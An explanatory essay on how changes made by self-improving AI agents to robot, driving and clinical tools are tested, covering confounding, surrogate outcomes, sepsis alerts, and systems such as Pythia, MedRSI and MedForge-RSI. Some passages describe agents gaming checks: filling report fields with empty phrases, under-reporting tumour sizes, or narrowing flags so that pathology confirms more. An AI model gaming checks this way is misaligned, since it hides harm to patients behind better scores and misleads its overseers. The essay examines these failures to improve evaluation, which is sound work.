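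In its ninth round of changes, Recursia revised how the robot lowers a book into an opening. One kind of refusal to release the book fell from eight cases to two. But completed insertions rose only from zero to one in ten on the development tasks and stayed at zero in ten on a separate selection set. The selection gate rejected the change because it required two more successes on the development tasks and one more on the selection set.

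In the eleventh round, a set of changes raised the number of completed tasks on the selection set from 7 to 11 out of 50. In one task, placing objects in a basket, the robot succeeded from two starting positions where it had failed before, but failed from two that used to work. The regression gate allowed only one loss per task, so it rejected the changes despite the overall gain.

This may have been a false rejection. In Wang's tests, 16 of 36 differences between the old and new skills' results didn't reappear when the comparisons were repeated. If each of the basket task's five earlier successes had a 90% chance of being repeated, a harmless change would lose two or more of them about 8% of the time. Repeating the trial after each apparent loss would make the gate more reliable.

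Recursia's records also illustrate Wang's formula. In one round, a repair raised the success rate for turning on a stove from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The longer task, which also involved moving a pan, stayed at 0 out of 10 because the robot kept losing the pan.

Unlike Wang's agents, Recursia could repair the handover from one skill to the next. In simulation, its success rate on ten long tasks rose from zero to 28.4% when the objects started in new positions and from zero to 53.4% when the instructions changed, with 500 attempts in each case. The tasks and software also differed from Wang's, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

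Chen and colleagues also ran Recursia on a real robot arm. It revised its skills through physical attempts at six simpler tasks, and they then froze the skills and tested them on three tasks that combined the simpler ones. Recursia's average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 26.7% for a system that had recorded its lessons only as written advice. Each system made only ten attempts at each combined task, but the difference on one task is clear. Recursia put a bowl on a plate and then a mug in the bowl in all ten attempts, while the other system did so in two. If the systems were equally good, Recursia would get a lead that large about one time in 2,800. It led 2 to 0 and 8 to 6 on the other two tasks, and would get leads at least that large 24% and 31% of the time if the systems were equally good.

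In simulation, Recursia could replay failures from the same starting point and use exact information about the scene to diagnose them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this information is often incomplete or expensive to obtain on a physical robot, and that resetting a real scene may be slow, unsafe or impossible.

### Which software do the miles test?

Road vehicles get far more physical trials than any laboratory robot, but their most serious failures are also far rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the US death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as a benchmark. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to drive that far.

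Fleets have since driven enough miles for researchers to measure outcomes less severe than death. In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result. The distance is still too short to say much about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 54% chance of causing none.

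These miles also come from many software versions. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks. Each version then drives eight million miles, about 3% of the distance needed for the test on deaths. If no one dies in those miles, the company can be 95% confident only that the version's death rate is less than about 34 times the human rate.

The company can learn more from events that happen more often. If the current version has one injury crash per million miles, an equally safe new version will average eight in its four weeks. If the company withdraws any version that reaches 14 crashes, it would wrongly withdraw an equally safe one about 3% of the time. It would catch a version with twice the crash rate 73% of the time, but only after 14 crashes. It would miss a 25% increase in the crash rate about 86% of the time.

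Pooling the miles from all versions gives a more precise average, but it describes the newest version only if that version resembles the earlier ones. The pooled miles are in effect a record of how well the company has been writing, checking and releasing software, which is useful as long as the company keeps working in much the same way. If an AI agent starts writing the changes, or revises the tests used to decide which ones are released, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about later versions.

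The company can also replay recorded drives with each new version before releasing it. A replay might show that the new software would have braked half a second earlier for a cyclist. But the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted to the earlier braking. To estimate that, the company has to simulate the other driver, and it needs evidence that simulated drivers react as real ones do.

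## Why can patient outcomes mislead about a changed clinical tool?

Like recorded drives, hospital records show only what happened, not what would have happened if patients had received different care. A new version of a sepsis alert changes the care, so old records aren't enough to tell whether it helps. Records made after its release can also mislead, because the alert has influenced the outcomes in them.

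### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of the programs learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real. Doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below the average.

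This is confounding, because the program couldn't separate the effect of asthma from that of intensive care. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 11% of other patients die. The program estimates the asthma patients' risk at 5% and recommends sending them home, where 25% would die.

A held-out test doesn't expose this mistake, because the asthma patients in the test records also went to intensive care, so the rule makes predictions on those records more accurate. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on 9,847 of the old patients and tested it on another 4,352. It predicted deaths slightly better than the alternatives, and it too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. An agent that revised such a tool to raise its score on old records would have reason to keep the rule.

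The project's researchers noticed the rule only because they could read it. Their neural networks were more accurate, but nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, so the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They chose a simpler model in which they could correct the asthma rule by changing one number. The newer model is also readable, and it rates chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is because these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care.

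Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. But a doctor deciding on a patient's care needs to know the risk under each option.

### An alert that works can look worse

Suppose the sepsis alert flags 1,000 patients who would each have a 30% chance of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, without early treatment. Nurses act on every alert, and early treatment halves the risk, so the hospital records 150 cases of shock instead of 300. The alert has prevented 150 cases, but it looks half as precise because only 15% of flagged patients develop shock, rather than 30%.

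Now suppose a program retrains the alert on these records, and the alert flags anyone whose estimated risk is at least 20%. It estimates a 15% risk for patients like these, so it stops flagging them. The next 1,000 get no early treatment, and 300 of them go into shock. Retraining on their records would bring the alerts back, and the cycle could repeat.

If r is the risk without treatment, c the share of alerts that nurses act on, and e the share of cases that treatment prevents, the recorded risk is

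r × (1 − c × e).

In the example, this is 30% × (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 15%. If the hospital records a risk of 22.5%, nurses may have acted on only half the alerts, or they may have acted on all of them with a treatment that prevents only a quarter of cases. The patients may also have had a 22.5% risk all along and received a useless treatment. A log of the nurses' actions supplies c, but it doesn't separate r from e. An acceptance rule that favours precision would select a version whose alerts nobody answers over one that leads to effective treatment, because the unanswered version's recorded precision would stay at 30%.

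Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this problem using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems. They varied how often doctors followed a model's advice and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of the cases it was meant to predict, then measured its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged. A model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once. If its specificity started at 80% and the loss is a share of that figure, as I.M. Matters (2023) reports it, false alarms would rise from 200 per 1,000 survivors to between 272 and 512.

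One tool can also distort the records used to build another. The death model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when Vaid and colleagues built it after a kidney injury model had been in use. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that uses several such tools could therefore damage the training data for one by improving another.

These are simulations, and they cover only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how well a recommendation will work or how many doctors will follow it. They found no updating method that worked in every case and conclude that hospitals may have to record when a model was used.

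### A harmful model can look better

An accurate model can also harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best prospects, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

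Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 600 survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 400 survive with treatment and 200 without. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. While the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUC is 0.60. When the hospital follows the model, 200 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71.

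Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a model with one yes-or-no feature:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
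| Nobody | Patients likely to have a good outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients likely to have a good outcome | Harm | Benefit |

The working sepsis alert belongs in the first row of the table, and the radiotherapy model in the last. Real hospitals are harder to place because doctors usually treat some of the patients already. The table still shows that "adopt the version with the higher AUC" can't be right as a general rule.

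Another common check is calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated on the old records and remains so when doctors use it to choose treatments, it is useless for those choices, because it can't have changed anyone's outcome. In the sepsis example, successful treatment makes the model poorly calibrated, because only 15% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. But poor calibration doesn't prove that the model helped, because the hospital may have begun to admit healthier patients.

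### Alerts that come after the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The alert program uses these orders in its calculation, so the patient's sepsis score jumps at 2:20. At 4:00, the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that compares the alert with those criteria would count it as a warning 1 hour and 40 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the alert.

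Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the accuracy of a widely used sepsis model depends on when its predictions are made. The model comes from Epic, a company that makes hospital record software. They tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only predictions from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors had acted (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test). Doctors had acted before the criteria were met in 84.8% of the sepsis cases.

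Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Both findings can be true, because an alert may speed up treatment by reminding a busy team of a patient they already suspect has sepsis. The restriction may also be too strict, because doctors order fluids and antibiotics for many reasons besides sepsis, and the cases they haven't yet noticed are probably also the hardest for a model to detect.

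Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. More than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, including Michigan. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested it on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores.

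| Study | Version | AUC by the usual method | AUC before doctors acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | First | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | Second | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second | 0.89 | No fall before antibiotics or cultures, 0.75 before the first lactate test |

The second version clearly depends less on the doctors' suspicions. The fall to 0.75 is harder to interpret because a related measure of precision rose. This suggests the restricted comparison covered a different mix of patients, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

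The second version's alerts were live in Wong and colleagues' study, so they could also have affected which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required signs of failing organs, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics could therefore help a patient meet the definition. It could also prevent a patient from meeting it, if early treatment kept the organs from failing. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so both effects were probably small, unless they cancelled out. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

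A tool's measured accuracy also depends on whether a study counts patients or predictions. Most studies take each patient's highest score before the onset of sepsis, whereas nurses see one score at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on 31,951 hospital stays, reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Wong and colleagues found a smaller difference, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.83 when they judged each prediction against the rest of the stay.

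Doctors and models also tend to catch the same patients. The model in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* identified 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff had begun screening within 30 minutes of triage, but 76% of the others. This may simply mean some cases are obvious. Still, the patients an alert could help most are in the second group, and an overall score doesn't show how well the model does with them.

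### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

A sepsis alert is supposed to reduce deaths, but deaths are too few and come too late to guide most changes. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Suppose a new threshold gets patients treated an hour sooner and lowers deaths from 10% to 9.6%. By the formula for comparing two robot controllers, the hospital would need about 87,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Together, the two groups would include about 23 times as many sepsis cases as Wong and colleagues' study.

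Hospitals therefore use surrogate outcomes, early measurements that stand in for what happens to the patient later. For a sepsis alert, the surrogate might be the time until the first antibiotic, which a hospital knows within hours.

A well-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide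 had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The drugs had suppressed the common, mostly harmless extra beats but made fatal irregular heartbeats more likely.

Extra heartbeats did predict death, so a good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter condition. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, then

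P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, we learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment the patient had. The whole effect of the treatment has to pass through the surrogate. In CAST it didn't, because the drugs also affected the heart in a way that the count of extra beats didn't measure.

Prentice's condition is nearly impossible to prove from one trial. Researchers more often check across many trials whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Blood pressure does well on this test as a surrogate for strokes. But that evidence covers only the treatments in those trials, and a new kind of treatment may have side effects that none of them had.

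The evidence linking early antibiotics to survival comes largely from hospitals where doctors chose whom to treat quickly, and confounding may account for part of the link. An agent changing an alert to shorten the average wait for antibiotics could lower the alert's threshold until most patients got them on arrival. Many of those patients would have no infection and would be exposed to side effects without any benefit. The average wait, used as a surrogate for survival, would improve, but its earlier link with survival would no longer hold.

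### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

The most direct remedy is random assignment. Suppose the program flags 2,000 patients with a 30% risk of shock, and a computer randomly chooses half of the alerts to show. If 150 patients in the group with alerts go into shock and 300 in the other group do, the difference is the effect of the alerts. The group without alerts also provides an undistorted estimate of the 30% risk, which the retraining program lacked before.

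If the change lowers the alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, the hospital needs to randomise only the patients who score between the two, since the others get the same treatment under either version. This makes the trial smaller. However, a nurse who receives alerts for some patients may become more watchful with all of them. Randomising whole wards to one version or the other avoids this but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

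When a trial isn't possible, researchers can try to imitate one from records. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial When a Randomized Trial Is Not Available*, Hernán and Robins (2016) recommend first describing the trial researchers would have liked to run, including who could enter, what the treatments are, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts, and then finding patients in the records who fit. The start of follow-up is easy to get wrong. If a study compares patients treated within six hours of an alert with everyone else, a patient who dies in the second hour before being treated counts as untreated, which makes the treatment look better than it is.

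The researchers then have to compare like with like. Suppose the hospital introduces a useless new threshold mainly on its well-staffed wards:

| Wards | New threshold | Old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 80 of 800 died (10%) | 20 of 200 died (10%) |
| Poorly staffed | 40 of 200 died (20%) | 160 of 800 died (20%) |
| All | 120 of 1,000 died (12%) | 180 of 1,000 died (18%) |

The new threshold appears to prevent a third of the deaths overall, but it makes no difference when patients are compared within each kind of ward. Such a comparison corrects only for factors that the hospital recorded. It also requires patients of each kind who received each treatment. If every asthma patient in the pneumonia data had gone to intensive care, no statistical method could use those data to show what happens to such patients at home.

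A less demanding way to randomise is to keep using the alert but withhold it from a small random group of patients. If the hospital hides 100 of every 1,000 alerts, it can expect about 30 cases of shock among those 100 patients and 135 among the other 900. The estimated benefit would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, which is precise enough to show that the alert works when the benefit is this large.

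The objection is that the hospital deliberately tells nobody about 100 people the program has identified as being in danger. If the alert is as good as supposed, 15 of them will go into shock when an alert could have prevented it. Caruana and colleagues say it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care to collect better data.

That is a strong argument against sending asthma patients home at random, because doctors already know that these patients need treatment. But nobody knows yet whether an untested alert helps, and it can do harm by distracting nurses or prompting needless antibiotics. Patients in the withheld group still get the care that everyone had before the alert existed, and their doctors can still notice sepsis themselves. Never withholding alerts can also harm patients. In the earlier example, the retraining program wrongly treated the alerts' success as evidence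 that they weren't needed and dropped them for 1,000 patients, which led to 150 extra cases of shock.

This reply weakens as evidence for the alert accumulates. Once the hospital has good reason to believe the alert works, it should stop withholding it, or test only changes whose value is still in doubt. The reply also doesn't cover warnings that plainly require action, such as a potassium level that could stop the heart.

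Randomised trials of clinical tools are practical. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care alone or with a visible warning from Epic's first sepsis model and a message to a pharmacist. Among the 598 patients they analysed, the median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the warning group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The combination helped patients even though the model did no better than guessing in one kind of evaluation, and the pharmacist's involvement may account for much of the benefit.

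### Does medicine supply its own tests?

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (July 2026) are more optimistic about clinical feedback in their survey of medical AI agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*. They call medicine "unusually well suited" to self-improving agents because clinical work already produces signals that can verify what an agent does. A program can immediately check whether the tumour size in a report matches the outline on the scan, and whether every required field is filled in. Later, a pathologist's examination of the tissue can confirm or refute a diagnosis made from a scan. Patient outcomes come last, and Zhu and colleagues call them the ultimate ground truth but concede that they involve long delays and confounding.

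These signals verify quite different things:

| Signal | What it verifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between report and scan outline | The report is consistent | Whether the outline is right |
| Pathology | Whether the sampled tissue is diseased | Patients who had no biopsy, and whether finding the disease helped |
| Laboratory values | The patient's condition at one moment | Patients nobody tested, and what caused a change |
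| Diagnosis codes | What the hospital wrote down | Whether the patient had the disease |
| Survival | The outcome itself | Whether the tool had anything to do with it |

Pathology is the most convincing early signal, but doctors take tissue only from patients they already suspect have a disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people scanned have cancer, and an agent's tool flags 150 people, 80 of whom have cancer. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, pathology confirms 53% of the tool's findings. The agent then revises the tool to flag only the 60 clearest cases, 57 of which are cancer. Pathology now confirms 95%, but the tool misses 43 cancers instead of 20, and the missed cancers may not be discovered for months or years.

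Laboratory values are objective, but they exist only for patients whom someone chose to test. In the pneumonia records, patients without a blood urea result had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. A missing value can therefore give a model information about the doctor's judgment.

Diagnosis codes are weaker evidence, because hospitals assign them partly for billing and change how they assign them. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that models for sepsis and delirium, which relied on such codes, shifted in calibration over time. The study suggests the codes may be the reason, since labels based on laboratory values are less likely to change, but it didn't test this explanation thoroughly.

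Whether a sepsis prediction counts as correct depends on the definition of sepsis, even when every definition is precise and computable. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and the same scores. Depending on the definition, between 1.2% and 2.9% of visits counted as sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital could therefore report a large improvement by switching definitions, without changing the model.

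Zhu and colleagues recognise that agents may exploit these checks, for example by filling every required field with empty phrases or under-reporting the size of tumours so that they seem stable between scans. They recommend combining several signals, so that cheating on one lowers the score on another, and having people examine a sample of high-scoring cases. This should catch many false reports.

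Their claim is therefore fairly sound for agents that read scans and write reports, if somebody also checks a random sample of the patients the agent cleared. It is much weaker for agents that change who gets treated. The early signals describe the patient but don't show what the treatment did. Survival does reflect the treatment, but the hospital still has to compare it with the survival of similar patients who were treated differently. Combining survival with the other signals doesn't provide that comparison.

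## How are changes to clinical AI tested before and after release?

Hospitals usually test a new version of a tool in stages. They start where a mistake can't affect anyone and work up to comparing patients treated with the old and new versions.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked past records | Whether the new version scores better on cases that nobody used to develop it | Whether today's patients resemble the records |
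| Records from other hospitals | Whether the tool depends on one hospital's scanners, patients or habits | Whether it works on live data |
| Silent trial | Whether it works on today's patients, and how many alerts it would send | How staff would respond |
| Randomised trial | What the tested version does to care and outcomes | Later versions and other settings |
| Staged release | Breakdowns and large harms, while few patients are exposed | Small or slow harms |
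| Monitoring | Changes in patients, data or use over the years | What caused a change |

Changes made by AI systems have barely begun to go through this sequence. Zhu and colleagues are optimistic about clinical feedback, but they call self-improving clinical systems an aspiration rather than a solved problem. The published tests of four such systems from 2026 used only past records, stored images and benchmark tasks.

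### A prompt that stopped finding patients

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital let a language model revise its own instructions. Their system, Pythia, reads a doctor's note and decides whether the patient has a particular symptom. One agent classifies 200 notes, others explain its mistakes, and others rewrite the prompt to avoid them. The researchers ran seven rounds for each of three symptoms and tested every version on another 200 notes. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and the "brain fog" of Long COVID in 3%.

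For brain fog, sensitivity (the share of true cases that the tool finds) swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In rounds 3 and 6 the prompt found no cases, yet its accuracy was at least 95%, because a tool that answers "no" to every note is right about everyone without the symptom. Sensitivity for the other two symptoms also fluctuated but never reached zero.

All three prompts performed worse at the end than at the start. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and precision, fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath. Cagan and colleagues conclude that prompts for rarer symptoms deteriorate more. The collapses fit that conclusion, but shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its F1 fell further than that of chest pain.

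Three per cent of 200 notes is six patients, so one missed case lowers sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Even if a prompt found all six, the researchers could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 39% of cases in general. A test with 100 cases of brain fog would need more than 3,300 notes, and clinicians would have to read all of them.

Pythia already went back to the previous prompt whenever F1 fell on the notes used for development. Cagan and colleagues tried two more safeguards. The first, a "guiding agent" that redirected the search when progress stalled, made the overfitting worse. With it, the best brain-fog prompt scored 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the others. The second, a simpler "selector agent", worked. It let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the best development score.

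It picked the first round for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds contributed nothing to the final tools. Those tools beat experts' keyword lists on brain fog and chest pain and did slightly worse on shortness of breath. The paper describes the brain-fog result as a 331% improvement, but the keyword list had flagged every note. The new tool's F1 was only 0.25, which could mean it found three of the six cases and raised 15 false alarms. The second round's prompt would have scored 0.44, but the development notes contained too few cases to show this.

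Developers can also tune a prompt on a set with a higher proportion of cases than a hospital would normally see. According to HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026), an earlier Massachusetts General study tuned its system on a balanced set of notes, then validated it at real-world prevalence. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* proposes rewarding a prompt for giving the same answers when someone rewords it, since a more accurate prompt isn't necessarily more stable.

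*MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for rare cases in its scoring. Its agent works in a test version of a hospital record system and writes its own procedures, such as how to check a patient's magnesium and order a replacement. Each procedure is scored by its average gain over working without it, weighted so that patients who need an order count as much in total as those who don't, however few they are. The comparison with no procedure proved necessary, since 29% of the procedures in the first five rounds of a preliminary experiment made the agent worse than having none, and 16% still did in the last five.

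### MedRSI's three further cohorts

An agent's change can work on the cases that prompted it but fail on later ones, so *MedRSI* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests each change again on later patients. The agent diagnoses glaucoma from eye photographs and heart disease from ultrasound. It looks for patterns in its errors and builds tools to correct them, such as a program that outlines parts of the optic nerve so that another program can measure them. A second AI model, which the researchers check against clinicians' ratings, grades each error from negligible to critical, and the agent prioritizes the most serious errors.

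A new tool enters the trial stage if it brings any gain on a first group of cases. MedRSI then freezes the tool and runs the agent with and without it on three more groups. It keeps the tool only if, on average, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on sick and on healthy people) rises by more than 0.5 points and clinical cost, which weights errors by their grade, does not rise. A tool that gained 3 points in one group and lost 1 and 2 in the others would fail, since its average gain is zero.

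Over 20 rounds, the agent proposed 118 tools, of which 41 entered trials and 16 were kept. Balanced accuracy on the final test rose from 56.2% to 94.1% for glaucoma and from 56.5% to 82.3% for heart disease.

Gains that large are unlikely to be luck, but the rule is much weaker for heart disease than it looks. The trial data for that task come from 19 people, so diagnosing one more person correctly raises the average by several points, enough to clear the half-point margin. The final test also has 19 people. The paper reports a 95% interval of 79.8% to 84.8% for the result, while the usual formula for 19 people gives a margin of about 18 points either way.

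The evidence is better on a private dataset of glaucoma patients, where each trial group had 130 eyes. A network that combines three kinds of eye examination gained 6.3 points when first tried, then 5.1, 6.8 and 5.6 points in the three trials. The finished agent reached 92.1%, compared with 87.8% for a model the researchers had developed themselves on the same data.

One copy of GPT-4o makes the diagnoses and another grades the errors, so both may miss the same things. More importantly, every case came from stored images and records. No doctor treated anyone differently because of MedRSI, so the results don't show any benefit to patients.

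### A broken test that let everything through

*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes more fully what can go wrong with an acceptance rule. The system detects faked medical images, such as a scan with a tumour added. The underlying model stays fixed, but in each of 20 rounds it analyses its errors on 40 labelled images, then writes notes for itself and small image-analysis programs.

Each proposal must pass two checks: it must not reduce the number of correct answers on the 40 images, and it may reduce the number by at most one on 100 separate validation images. Suppose a change makes 5% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, which lowers accuracy by three percentage points. It would pass the second check more than a quarter of the time, and both checks about one time in ten. The true chance of passing both is probably higher, because the agent writes its changes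 to correct errors on those same 40 images.

The best version raised average accuracy on four small test sets from 75.0% to 84.4%. On a final set of 4,000 images, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.9% on clean images and from 59.0% to 70.5% on images distorted by printing, resizing or screen capture. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of genuine clean scans labeled fake fell from 46% to 11%, but the share of fakes missed rose from about 1% to 14%. In a hospital where 10 of every 1,000 scans were fake, false alarms per 1,000 scans would fall from about 457 to 106, and missed fakes would rise from almost none to one or two. Half of the test images were fake, so a hospital can't use overall accuracy to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth the extra missed fakes.

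The acceptance test failed for a day because a five-character mistake in its scoring code made the old and new versions tie on every proposal, and a tie counted as a pass. One version finished at 69.5% with the broken test and later reached 87.0% with a working one, but 87.0% was the best of three runs on different images. The other two reached 76.5% and 74.5%, and all three averaged 79.3%. That average is about ten points above the run with the broken test, less than the 17.5 points Chen and Feng attribute to the acceptance test, and no better than the 79.5% of the model that had learned nothing. Another version averaged 84.0% over two runs, which is a more credible gain.

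Changes that pass individually can also do harm when combined. In one run, seven changes that had each passed took effect in the same round. The system then caught only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds didn't repair it. Chen and Feng have since added a check on each batch as a whole, and another that flags the test as unreliable if the old version can't reproduce answers it is known to get right. As with MedRSI, the tests used stored images, and nobody measured whether patients were better off.

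### Other hospitals and silent trials

A tool can do well on locked records by learning something specific to the place they came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from almost without error. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the X-rays from one system and about 1% from the other two, so identifying the system was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

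An agent that tries hundreds of changes has more chances to find such a shortcut than a team that tries three. Testing the tool on records from other hospitals reveals the shortcut, provided the agent doesn't see the results and revise the tool to suit those hospitals too. But these are old records that someone has usually cleaned and completed, whereas on a live ward a blood test result may arrive two hours late or in different units.

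A silent trial runs the tool on current patients without showing its output to the people treating them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images had changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

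The failure harmed no infants because no doctor had seen the predictions. For the sepsis alert, a silent trial would also show whether the lower threshold sends 25 alerts a day or 60, but not whether nurses would respond to them. If the old alert stays live during the trial, it still affects patients' outcomes, so the hospital can't tell which version predicts better just by comparing each version's predictions with those outcomes.

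### What does patient evidence cost?

A randomised trial can measure what a change does for patients, but the outcomes that matter are often rare, so the trial must be large. Suppose 5% of patients on a ward suffer a serious complication and a new version of a tool raises this to 6%. A trial would need about 8,150 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by the formula for comparing two robot controllers. A hospital with 2,000 suitable patients a year would take about eight years to enrol them.

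The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading breast X-rays (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them find suspicious areas.

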